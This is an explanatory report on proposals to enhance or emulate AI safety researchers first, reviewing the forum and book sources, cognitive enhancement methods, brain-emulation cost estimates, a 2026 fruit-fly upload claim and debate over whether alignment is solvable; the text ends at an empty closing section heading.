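# Should AI Safety Researchers Be the First People Enhanced or Emulated?

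## What has been proposed, by whom, and in what words

Some people who work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have suggested that if a technique can make human minds much smarter, or run them on computers, the people trying to make AI safe should be among the first to get it. They argue that everyone else would gain from the work those people then did. Neither technology yet exists in any strong form. This researchers-first proposal has no official text and no campaign behind it. It appears in a conference talk, some forum threads, two long online dialogues and a few web pages attached to a 2025 book, and their authors differ a good deal over who should get what, and when.

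### Alignment, enhancement and emulation

The alignment problem is how to make an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. Developers train a modern system by adjusting billions of numbers until its output scores well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. A system that scores well in training may still behave differently in situations the training did not cover. With a chatbot, people can usually notice the fault and retrain. People in this debate are mostly concerned with superintelligence, an AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task, and many of them doubt that anyone would get a second try at aligning one. In this report, a safety researcher is someone who works on alignment or on other ways to prevent catastrophe from AI, including policy. Alignment researchers are the narrower technical group.

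Enhancement means raising a healthy person's mental ability above its normal level, by genes, drugs, devices or other means. Strictly speaking, this includes drinking coffee, but the proposals concern much larger gains, on the scale of turning a good scientist into a great one, or a great scientist into one more capable than any in history.

An emulation, also called an upload, is a computer program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. The usual reference is a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Most of the methods under discussion involve preserving a brain, slicing it and scanning the slices, so the biological original would not survive. The attraction is that an operator could copy an emulation many times and, on fast enough hardware, run it faster than a living brain. The speed-up is the number of years an emulation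 experiences for each calendar year. At a speed-up of 100, an emulation could do a century of work in one calendar year.

Nearly all of this writing comes from two overlapping communities, rationalists and effective altruists. Rationalists gather around LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 for people who want to reason better, and AI risk has always been one of its main subjects. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, and many of them have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe ranks near the top. Members of both groups post half-formed ideas, argue about them in the comments, and move on. This makes the record unusually rich, but readers can easily mistake a stray remark for a settled position because both appear on the same website.

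### From a 2011 talk to a 2025 book

The record effectively starts with a talk that Anna Salamon gave at AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The talk was joint work with Carl Shulman. Both were then on the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at that time called the Singularity Institute. MIRI (2014) did not release the video, slides and transcript until January 2014, but the AGI Conference's *Schedule* (2011) lists the talk, under a slightly different title, on the afternoon of Thursday 4 August 2011, in a workshop on the ethics of advanced AGI.

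Salamon and Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, were worried about arms races, in which each side drops safety to gain speed. Suppose the leading side is four years ahead, as Salamon said the United States was over the next country to build a nuclear bomb. If it gets to emulation first and has enough hardware to run its emulated staff a thousand times faster than living people, the staff would have four thousand years of working time in those four years, or four hundred at a speed-up of a hundred. They could spend that time designing careful safety measures and still finish first.

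In the abstract for the talk *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon also argued that running researchers as fast emulations would push AI design towards deep theory and away from brute force. To a mind running a thousand times faster, computers would seem a thousand times slower, so researchers would have a great deal of time to think for each unit of computing power. Fast emulations running in many copies could also monitor later, less humanlike AI systems.

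Salamon did not name a profession from which to choose people for emulation. The abstract mentions "advance preparation in the selection of candidates for brain emulation", drawing on what psychologists already know about people. It also mentions institutions that give emulations good incentives. That sounds like screening for character at least as much as for expertise. In the talk itself she went further, saying that with emulations one could test a person, restart them from a saved copy, test them again, and fit them into very carefully designed roles. She showed a picture of a panopticon, a prison in which a guard can see every inmate, and acknowledged that moral objections might rule out the whole approach.

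She also acknowledged a weakness in the plan, which is that the advances in hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience needed for emulation would also help people build brain-like AI that isn't a copy of anyone. She was "most uncertain about" whether emulation could come first, and concluded only that the idea deserved investigation. The abstract opens with an informal poll in which the vast majority of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit thought emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer, though these participants don't represent wider opinion. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same worry to argue against the research. A finished emulation might help, but the work leading to it could give dangerous knowledge to people building AI. The post makes an exception for the case where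 another group has already worked out the brain's dangerous algorithms, because an emulation project would then add little further risk and a race to finish one might be worth trying.

A 2016 LessWrong post about emulations that edit themselves into superintelligence returned to Salamon's question about candidates. Its author reasoned that early scanning would probably destroy the brain and might well fail, so the first volunteers would tend to have a high tolerance for risk, a worrying trait in someone who may go on to alter their own mind. A commenter proposed starting with people who had paid a cryonics company to freeze their brains after death. Effective altruists among them could ask for early revival and accept a higher chance that a botched scan would erase them for good. Ideally, a steady stream of volunteers who cared about friendly AI, an older name for aligned AI, would go first,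 and nobody else would be emulated until a friendly AI existed. The commenter suspected that this last part would fail if several groups around the world were competing.

Going first would be more a danger than a privilege, but the comment also calls for a ban on everyone else, which is more than most later writers have wanted. Another LessWrong post, written after Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*, came closer to naming a profession. It raised the possibility that Alcor, a cryonics organisation, might try to revive friendly-AI researchers first, but rated the matter a low priority for this decade or this century. The fear behind both suggestions is older. In a thread from when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, one LessWrong user pointed out that early uploading might be very expensive. In that case, the best-funded AGI researchers would get it before the safety-minded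 ones and use the extra speed to build AGI sooner.

In a ten-minute talk, the researcher David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad, set out a technical plan for getting human uploads before 2040 with unlimited funding. The LessWrong user jacobjacob then organised a written discussion with davidad, Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, published in November 2023 as *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*. In a sentence people now quote, jacobjacob wrote in the introduction that uploading seems to offer an alternative to slowing general AI down or speeding alignment research up, which can look like the only ways to make the future go well. Alignment researchers could be left as they are and "simply" run faster (the scare quotes are jacobjacob's). Jacobjacob compared this with OpenAI's Superalignment project, which aimed to build an automated alignment scientist, and thought a copied human might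 plausibly come with a better guarantee of good values than a language model would.

One participant in the dialogue defended that last claim by arguing that human minds mostly go wrong in ways other humans recognise, so an emulation's failures would be easier to spot. On this view, it matters whether the emulation would be a human-like mind or only a "humanish" one, which behaves like a person but works differently underneath. The participant expected experiments to settle the question, since researchers could check whether an emulation's responses had the same causes as a living brain's.

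The rest covers microscopes, membrane proteins, lab-grown brain tissue and money, with the cost put at around $100 billion. The participants did not discuss which alignment researchers they had in mind, how many, or who would pick them. They also never reached a list of questions that included what would follow from success. The list also included a limitation davidad had raised earlier, that the first upload might resemble H.M., a patient who could not form new memories. This would seriously limit a researcher expected to do a thousand years of work.

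*Upgrading the AI Safety Community* is a LessWrong dialogue from around the end of 2023 (its two participants treat a December 2023 post about gene editing in adults as recent). One participant named the AI safety community as among the world's best candidates to work out enhancement as it came along and to be "the first to ride each wave". This participant cared more about policy work and a pause in AI development than about technical alignment, and quoted Yudkowsky's doubt that even a century of unenhanced research would be enough.

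The dialogue also proposes an order for trying techniques on people. The suggestion is that effective altruists who donate kidneys to strangers or volunteered for early Covid vaccine trials should instead offer their brains for safety trials, so that the community understands a technique "before it gets tried on people like Yudkowsky, Christiano, Sutskever, or Wentworth". Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, and John Wentworth is an independent alignment researcher. Nothing in the dialogue suggests that any of the four had asked for this. The proposal reverses the 2016 comment, in which the safety-minded took the risk themselves in order to be at the front. Here, less prominent members of the community take the risk, and the most prominent ones get the technique after it has been tested.

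The other participant was uneasy. They would probably volunteer for such trials themselves, but thought this made them an outlier, and said that heavy social pressure on people to experiment with their brains would be "pretty horrific". They wanted people to do no more than mention that the option exists or report how their own attempt had gone. They added that early trials would more likely enrol people with conditions such as Alzheimer's than healthy volunteers. Later, while listing very large projects for the field, the pair mentioned in passing "emulating the brains of top alignment researchers", which they said people had "of course" already proposed. The pair had warned at the start that they were setting out their concepts more than making an argument.

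Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, give the most considered version of the proposal in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), on the page *Why would making humans smarter help?*. The book argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They think alignment is solvable in principle, but that humans are not yet at the level where believing they have a solution is good evidence that they do, any more than it was for medieval alchemists. They don't favour handing the problem to an AI, because an AI clever enough to solve it would be clever enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer. They prefer to enhance humans, who they say come "pre-aligned", with the same basic motives as the rest of us. They suggest that someone a step or two beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might learn to catch their own rationalisations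 and stop expecting ideas to work when they won't.

Yudkowsky and Soares then write, in a passage critics like to quote, of "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" who would help the planet through the transition to superintelligence. But they also say that humanity should proceed carefully, that the idea has practical and ethical problems, and that people are right to worry about a power grab. They expect those problems to be manageable if the people chosen are visibly altruistic and charitable from the start, their intelligence rises only slowly, and they work inside a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives. They do not explain how anyone would establish that the people chosen are altruistic, or how anyone would build the institution.

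Their other, much larger condition is that AI development stop first. They reject the idea of enhancing a crack team while the AI race continues, because they think even people well past Einstein's level probably could not design a safe superintelligence under that time pressure. They picture a large number of enhanced researchers with years or decades to work. They call it very uncertain whether the plan would succeed, present it as the most promising of several paths worth funding, and tell readers who dislike it to support the shutdown anyway and argue about enhancement afterwards.

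### Everyone, the job, or the people now in it

These writers' proposals vary widely in strength. The mildest is for humans in general to become smarter, with no group going first. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen takes this position and argues for wide access. He wrote four of the ten pieces on the reading list that Yudkowsky and Soares offer to biotechnologists.

A stronger request is to enhance whoever is working on alignment when a technique arrives. It selects people by their job, so the first recipients might be mathematicians who have never posted on LessWrong, or people now in primary school. Salamon and Shulman make this request only by implication, since somebody has to do the safety work in those four thousand years. Yudkowsky and Soares are a clearer example. In If Anyone Builds It's *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, which asks scientists, funders and policymakers to get in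 touch, they write about researchers with augmented intelligence but never propose themselves or their colleagues. They also see uses for smarter people outside alignment, such as drafting treaties, or speeding up medicine so that there is less reason to rush towards superhuman AI.

Their reading list hints at who these researchers would be. Seven of its entries concern the germline (genetic changes in embryos or reproductive cells), which would affect people not yet born, and two concern adults. Children take about twenty years to grow up, which is too long if superintelligence is close, and one participant in *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* set embryo selection aside for that reason. Halting AI development for decades could leave enough time. In the book's plan, the shutdown therefore gives existing researchers more time and also allows a new team, which does not include them, to grow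 up.

The strongest proposal, to enhance or emulate the people who do AI safety research today, is rare in print. The clear statements of it are the remark about Yudkowsky, Christiano, Sutskever and Wentworth, the passing mention of top alignment researchers' brains in the same dialogue, and the forum post about Alcor whose author was content to wait a century. The 2016 commenter wanted people with the right concerns, whether or not they were researchers. Jacobjacob's line about running alignment researchers faster could mean today's researchers or their successors. No organisation endorses the strongest version in any of these texts.

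It still deserves serious consideration. If a technique that works on adults arrived within ten years, "whoever works on alignment" would mostly mean the people who work on it now, so the milder request would become the stronger one without anyone having argued for it.

### Where the money comes from

There is very little funding for any of this, and most of it goes to enhancement for people in general. The clearest example is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants with money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In 2026 it opened a themed round called Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment, worth $2–4 million out of an estimated $20–40 million for the year. Applications closed on 8 July, and the fund scheduled its recommendations for the end of November. The fund's stated reason for the round is that smarter humans could keep pace with AI, economically and ecologically,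 when AI might otherwise replace them. In its announcement, the fund invites technical research and philosophical work on how people should use such technologies, and asks which of them could help "humans everywhere" to thrive. The announcement contains nothing about enhancing safety researchers first. In the same year the fund ran a separate track, with the same budget, on avoiding concentrations of authority.

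This is a small circle, and the same few people appear repeatedly. Randal Koene interviewed Tallinn, Sandberg and Ben Goertzel for a 2019 workshop on emulation and AI safety, according to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*. Koene founded Carboncopies, which promotes emulation research, and Goertzel had introduced the 2011 workshop where Salamon spoke. In May 2024 Sandberg co-chaired a two-day meeting of 60 experts in Berkeley on whether emulation and neurotechnology could help with alignment, according to the Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI*.

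The circle has also complained about its funding. In the 2023 dialogue on upgrading the community, one participant said that MIRI wanted intelligence amplification, while the effective altruist funders had the money and preferred other approaches to alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares offer to introduce scientists to possible backers but offer no grants of their own. Davidad's $100 billion is at least 25,000 times the size of a $2–4 million round.

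Benson-Tilsen is one of the advisers, called Recommenders, for the 2026 round, but does not have the final say over grants. In earlier personal writing, Benson-Tilsen favoured reproductive genetics as the route most likely to work, but noted that it can benefit only future children. Applicants with an emulation project would first have to change Benson-Tilsen's mind about whether it was safe.

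## Which techniques could reach a living researcher, and when

Enhancing today's safety researchers requires a technique that works on adults. That rules out embryo selection, the only genetic enhancement now on sale. A fertility clinic creates several embryos, reads the DNA of each, and adds up thousands of small genetic differences to estimate which embryo would score highest on some trait. The parents then pick one. Embryo editing would change the DNA itself, but it has to be done while there are only one or a few cells, so that every later cell inherits the change. An adult has about 86 billion neurons, each with its own copy of the DNA, so an edit would have to be made separately in many of them.

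If an embryo were selected and implanted in January 2027, the child would be born that autumn, turn 20 in 2047, and probably not finish a doctorate until the 2050s. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) puts the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and computing trends in the 2030s, and the median in the latest large expert survey at 2047. Embryo selection therefore fits only a plan with a long halt to AI development, like the one Yudkowsky and Soares favour. Ehud Karavani and colleagues also calculated in 2019 that choosing the best of ten embryos would add only about 2.5 IQ points on average, though genetic predictors have improved since.

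### Drugs, currents and implants

Stimulants are the only kind of enhancement available to researchers today. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamines raise levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, two chemicals that help regulate attention and motivation. Modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, keeps people awake by a mechanism that pharmacologists understand less well. In a 2020 meta-analysis of healthy adults who weren't short of sleep, Carl Roberts and colleagues found an average improvement on mental tests of 0.12 standard deviations for modafinil and 0.21 for methylphenidate, and no reliable improvement for amphetamine. Those gains would equal two or three points on an IQ test, for as long as the dose lasts.

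Even this may not carry over to hard problems. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy volunteers the same three drugs or a placebo and asked them to solve knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of objects within a weight limit. On the drugs the volunteers spent more time and made more moves, but the sets they chose were worth less. Those who had done best on the placebo tended to get worse by the most, which is discouraging if the plan is to give the drugs to people who already think well. In any case, doctors can prescribe these drugs, so there is no need for a scheme to decide who gets them first.

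Brain stimulation sends a weak current through electrodes on the scalp, or magnetic pulses through the skull, to make neurons in one region more or less likely to fire. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions of direct current stimulation and found no reliable effect on thinking in healthy people. Repeated sessions look more promising. In 2022 Shrey Grover and colleagues gave people aged 65 to 88 twenty minutes of rhythmic stimulation a day for four days. The volunteers remembered more words from a list, and the gains lasted at least a month. This is encouraging for older people, but recalling a list of words is a much simpler task than developing a theory of alignment.

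Implanted brain-computer interfaces use electrodes to pick up the firing of neurons and software to translate it into text or movement. Some also send signals back. The hope for enhancement is that a person could use outside computing power as if it were part of their own mind, but so far the devices have mostly restored lost abilities. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had produced 62 words a minute through an implant, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The closest result to improved thinking came in 2018, from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Robert Hampson and colleagues improved their recall by roughly a third by stimulating the hippocampus, which the brain needs for forming memories, with patterns based on each patient's own activity. Nobody has shown that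 an implant makes a healthy person reason better than they would with a keyboard and a screen, and few surgeons would operate on a healthy person's brain to test it.

The brain's own processing speed may also set a limit that better electrodes won't remove. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) models an augmented person as a brain plus a device. The device can grow without limit, but the brain can exchange information with it only as fast as the brain can process that information. Any decision that has to be the person's own is therefore still limited by the brain's natural capacity. Kitamura proposes raising that capacity by adding lab-grown brain tissue, though the risk to the person's identity rises as the graft gets larger. The argument is theoretical and has no measurements behind it, but it raises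 a problem for a researchers-first plan, because if the device does most of the thinking, the plan has recreated the AI that the researchers were supposed to check.

### Editing the genes in an adult brain

*Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, published in December 2023 by the LessWrong users GeneSmith and kman, proposed injecting tiny fat droplets or disabled viruses carrying molecular machinery that rewrites single letters of DNA. If these particles reached neurons throughout the brain and made hundreds of edits in each, the very small effects of the edits might add up to a large gain in intelligence. This is the most ambitious proposal that would leave a researcher alive and physically intact, and it accounts for much of the interest in adult enhancement in this community.

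Nobody has tried these edits in healthy people, so there is no evidence yet of a gain. One obstacle is delivery, since the brain's blood vessels keep most large particles out. Another is the number of edits, because each one adds some risk of a change in the wrong place. The third obstacle, and the hardest to assess, is that the edits may not work in adults. Geneticists found these variants by comparing people who had carried them since conception, and some of the variants presumably work by shaping the brain as it grows. Changing them in an adult brain could have a fraction of the effect, or none, and researchers could find out only by experimenting on adult animals or people.

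Medical progress since then has come from single edits. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease by correcting one DNA letter in his liver cells, using an editor they had designed for him within months. That same year, researchers corrected single disease mutations in the brains of mice. Neither is close to making hundreds of edits across a healthy human brain. GeneSmith's focus also shifted to embryos, the subject of the 2025 LessWrong post *How to Make Superbabies*. Even with generous funding, ten years would be an optimistic guess for a first serious trial in adults.

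### How an emulation would be made

Emulation is much further off than any of these, but its potential benefits are far greater. It would take three steps. In scanning, technicians image slices of a preserved brain in enough detail to show the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. In translation, software traces each neuron from slice to slice, lists its connections, and assigns every neuron and synapse numbers that describe its behavior. In simulation, a computer uses those numbers to calculate the activity of the whole network from moment to moment, and also simulates some kind of body and surroundings.

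Translation is the least developed step. A connectome, the complete wiring diagram of a brain, shows which neurons connect but not how strongly they affect each other. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) therefore want recordings of the living brain at work, to set those strengths and to check the finished model. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The best result for *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, is roughly half. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep such recordings partial in mammals for the foreseeable future, so researchers would have to learn in small animals how structure predicts behaviour and then apply the rule to people.

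They also distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which merely gives the right outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate their style and opinions. Asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. This difference is crucial for a safety researcher because colleagues would rely on the copy's judgement in situations that no record of the original covers.

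Brain maps are still small. Research teams have complete connectomes for the roundworm C. elegans and the adult fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain. People have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that piece.

### What a scan would cost

Most cost estimates for a human scan depend mainly on how many instruments would have to run and for how long. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, davidad calculates this on the spot, for the first time, at jacobjacob's request. Both of davidad's routes start with about 1,400 cubic centimetres of brain and spinal cord. Expansion microscopy soaks tissue in a gel that swells, here by a factor of 11 in each direction, so that ordinary optics can pick out details that would otherwise be too small. This multiplies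 the volume by 1,331, to about 1.9 cubic metres. The first route images the expanded tissue with light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate one thin plane at a time. The second uses beamlines at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays.

| | Light-sheet microscopes | Synchrotron beamlines |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded tissue to image | 1.9 m³ | 1.9 m³ |
| Speed of one instrument | 10,000 cubic microns a second | 1 mm³ a minute |
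| Total instrument time | about 6 million years | about 3,000 years |
| Instruments needed to finish in ten years | 600,000 | 300 |
| Price of each | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Total for instruments | $120 billion | $3 billion |

Neither total includes research or running costs. Someone in the dialogue worked out that 600,000 microscopes, at one per square metre, would fill a hall about 780 metres on each side, with roughly the floor area of Tesla's Nevada factory.

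The cheap route depends on two things that nobody has yet shown. One is speed. Synchrotrons at the time took about ten minutes per cubic millimetre, and davidad assumed that further research would make them ten times faster, which seemed uncontroversial. Without that improvement the bill is at least $30 billion. (Even with it, the sum comes to about 3,600 years, which davidad rounded down.)

The other assumption is that the size and shape of a synapse reveal which proteins it holds. The $3 billion scan would work only if this is true, because X-rays can distinguish very few proteins. Davidad argues that people react too quickly for chemicals to diffuse far, so fast thinking must be electrical, except where signals cross a synapse, and must happen at cell membranes, where voltages exist. How a neuron responds to a signal depends on the proteins in its membrane, and probably dozens of kinds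 matter. Light microscopes can distinguish many proteins if they carry coloured tags, although nobody knows how to tag enough of them in the same tissue. Davidad thought that memories probably depend on protein densities that shape doesn't fully reveal, and put the chance that membrane proteins would be an obstacle at around 70%. Testing the assumption would take the same tagging methods that the cheap route is supposed to avoid, though only on samples from each region of the brain.

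Faster microscopes have already improved the expensive route. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which an ordinary laboratory microscope imaged about a million cubic microns of mouse cortex, measured before expansion, in six and a half hours. That is nearly six times davidad's rate, and would reduce the number of microscopes needed from 600,000 to a little over 100,000. Much of that saving would disappear if the tissue needed several rounds of staining to show all the proteins.

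Another way to check the total is to start from the cost per neuron, including tracing and checking. Zanichelli and colleagues put this at about $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The project's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), shows the cost per neuron falling towards $1 by 2030. At $1, the total would be $86 billion, close to davidad's first figure. It would be sensible to expect a human scan to cost tens of billions of dollars, and $3 billion only if several uncertain things all go well.

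### An emulation that could not learn

Even if the scan succeeds and the emulation wakes up, it might be unable to form new memories, like H.M., the patient in davidad's comparison. The brain stores lasting memories largely by strengthening, weakening, adding and removing synapses, a process neuroscientists call plasticity. A scan records the synapses at one instant, but not the rules by which they would have changed over the next hour or year. In a simulation without those rules, the synapses would be unable to change.

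In the comments on the dialogue, davidad extended the warning to uploads made by any process known so far. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had objected there that the argument from reaction times covers thoughts lasting about three seconds, but the thinking people want from an emulation takes minutes or longer and may depend on changes that aren't electrical. Another commenter added that some of the worm's learning takes place in proteins inside single neurons, so a map of connections would miss it.

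How much this matters depends on what research consists of. One commenter suggested uploading a mathematics olympiad gold medallist just before the exam. The frozen copy may well score about the same as the original, since solving such a problem can feel like looking inward until the answer appears. A second commenter thought most of the figuring-out had happened during the months of practice beforehand. On this view, a frozen copy of the physicist Edward Witten would know an enormous amount of string theory but never write another groundbreaking paper, because it could not build new knowledge on top of new knowledge.

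The second commenter seems right about alignment in particular. Nobody has solved it yet, so a researcher can't just apply what they knew on the day of the scan. They have to form new concepts, work with them for months and notice what is wrong with them. A frozen emulation could leave itself notes, but it would have to understand them from the beginning every time it restarted. This would remain true throughout the four thousand subjective years that the staff would get in Salamon's example of a four-year lead and a thousandfold speed-up.

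Emulations without memory might still be useful if a hypothesis called factored cognition is true. Under this hypothesis, people can break any large intellectual task into small pieces, each short enough for a worker who knows nothing of the others. Thousands of forgetful copies might then do together what one person does over a career. Davidad was very unsure whether the hypothesis is true, and reported that Yudkowsky thought an emulation without memory would be useless for reducing the risk. Davidad also doubted that emulation would save the world even with plasticity solved, and had stopped pursuing it partly for that reason.

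Zanichelli and colleagues grade emulations by how long they can go on learning, from seconds to days to years. An emulated researcher would need to keep learning for years. Nobody has a method for watching individual synapses change across a whole living mammalian brain for that long, and the scan that shows all of them kills the animal.

### The fruit fly of March 2026

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Davidad had credited Andregg and another engineer with the original $100 billion estimate. In a video that spread widely online, a virtual fly walks over sand, stops to clean its antennae and eats a slice of banana, while points of light flicker in a brain beside it. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called it a real uploaded animal with "91% behavior accuracy" and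 looked forward to human uploads that retain their values and run fast enough to keep pace with AI. He did not explain how the 91% was measured, but he did say that the fly could not form long-term memories.

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained that the team had combined models published by other researchers. It did not repeat the 91% figure. The brain is a simplified network of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, taken from a real fly's connectome. Each neuron adds up incoming signals, which leak away over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world, such as sugar on a leg, into activity in the matching sensory neurons. It then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and uses their activity to steer a separate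 body model.

That last connection is the weak point. A real fly has more than a thousand of these command neurons. The engineers used a handful and set by hand how strongly each affected the body. The body's controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, and the brain model could only send them commands such as go forward or turn. Most of the visual activity in the video had little effect on what the fly did. The engineers wrote that plasticity, learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing, and that nobody should take the work as proof that wiring alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

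*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay published that month, points out that the video would look much the same if someone replaced the brain model with three rules (groom when dusty, eat when there is sugar, otherwise walk). The video therefore can't show whether the simulated brain is doing anything meaningful.

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues made the same point with an experiment. They used reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training, to connect a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body, and the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says that any random network connected this way might make the fly walk, and that Eon hadn't published enough detail to show that its model did better. Philip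 Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and lead author of the brain model it used, largely agreed. He said that Eon's result was not a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

Some of the criticism came from people who want emulation to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advises Eon, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Carboncopies, the foundation that Randal Koene started, called for agreed tests of success in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*. Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. That may be so, but the fly is near the bottom of that scale, and a copied safety researcher would need to be near the top.

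The fly does show that engineers can now run a whole insect brain's wiring in a loop with a body, which they could not do when davidad gave his talk. The data are also improving quickly. Eon's model had no equivalent of a spinal cord, but in September 2026 Google Research and Janelia released a map of more than 166,000 neurons from a male fly, including its nerve cord (TechSpot, *Google mapped a fly's nervous system*, 2026).

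### From a fly to a person

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade and cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It estimates that emulating a mouse would cost at least $1 billion and a human at least $10 billion, and that the human project could start in about a decade at the earliest. The Allen Institute, which had a scientist on the report, says human emulation is likely a few decades away.

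The next large step would be a mouse connectome, and estimates of when it will be finished depend heavily on funding. The McGovern Institute at MIT reports that researchers expect it to take another 10 to 15 years. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that recent advances in expansion microscopy, protein tagging and automatic tracing could make it possible in about five years for $100 million. Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, so a few large donations could change these dates considerably.

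AI could also change them. In the 2023 dialogue, davidad expected it to speed up image analysis first, modelling soon after, and the manufacture and repair of microscopes last. Another participant worried that it seemed harder to hand over the work of finding out why a simulation disagrees with the living tissue. The scan might be bad, the model might be wrong, or the brain might depend on something nobody thought to measure.

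These dates also don't account for whether an emulation would preserve a particular person's character, which a researchers-first plan needs. Zanichelli and colleagues set that question aside, so a project could succeed on their terms by producing a working human brain model that isn't recognisably anyone. That would be a major advance for neuroscience, but there would be little point in choosing whose brain to scan.

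A first emulation might also be slow. Schons describes the nearest thing to a human-scale model, which researchers at Fudan University in China ran in 2024 on 14,000 graphics processors. It had all 86 billion neurons, but the team guessed the wiring from a coarse MRI scan of one of its own members and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the synapses it should have. Each second of brain activity took two minutes to compute. To reach Salamon's thousandfold speed-up, the same program would have to run 120,000 times faster, even without the missing synapses or the machinery for memory. Schons now thinks it plausible that readers of the essay will live to see the first human brain running on a computer. Schons first took up the subject hoping to make AI safer, but is less sure of that motive now because AI is moving so fast.

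## Would faster or smarter researchers solve alignment in time?

The speed of AI progress is only one of the things that could defeat the plan. The urgency argument for enhancing or emulating safety researchers has four premises:

1. Alignment is solvable.
2. Today's researchers will not solve it with the abilities and the time they have.
3. With more ability, or more time to think, they or their successors would solve it.
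4. They would get that ability or time, and finish the work, before anyone builds a dangerous AI.

Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the ones above it are true, would give the whole argument about a 24% chance. That may justify a lot of effort when everyone's life is at stake, but there might be better uses for the same money.

The argument also depends on people using the solution. A commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* pointed out that the world already has a completely effective safety strategy, which is not to build strong AGI, but won't follow it everywhere. The commenter saw no reason to expect people to follow a strategy from a team of uploads any more widely.

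### Are today's researchers failing?

Few people in this debate think alignment is impossible. Even Yudkowsky, who is among the most pessimistic, writes in *AGI Ruin* that none of his argument is about impossibility in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that work in practice. One exception is Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who argues that nobody could fully control a superintelligence. Neither position has been proved. If Yampolskiy is right, enhanced researchers could at best establish that sooner, though it would still be worth knowing.

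People disagree much more about the researchers now working on the problem. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* reposted a tweet in which Yudkowsky said he no longer believed this civilisation would get to alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work. He thought it would need intelligence augmentation first.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, also thought the field was not on track when he wrote *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* in 2023. Developers relied on human supervision to align their models, and people would not be able to supervise superhuman ones reliably. But he considered this a solvable machine-learning problem that scientists could study experimentally as models improved. He worried that the effort was too small, at a time when one estimate put full-time technical safety researchers at 300. If he was right, the obvious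 remedy is to hire more researchers, which is quicker than genetic enhancement.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He thought these problems were mostly "ordinary engineering challenges" and expected existing alignment techniques to keep working through further advances in AI, as they had through earlier ones. Events so far fit Pope's view better than Yudkowsky's. Models have become far more capable since 2023, and developers still steer them, imperfectly, with methods that grew out of those they used then. But Yudkowsky's prediction concerns AI that is much smarter than its overseers, and a decade of success with weaker systems would not refute it.

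### The hundred-years exchange

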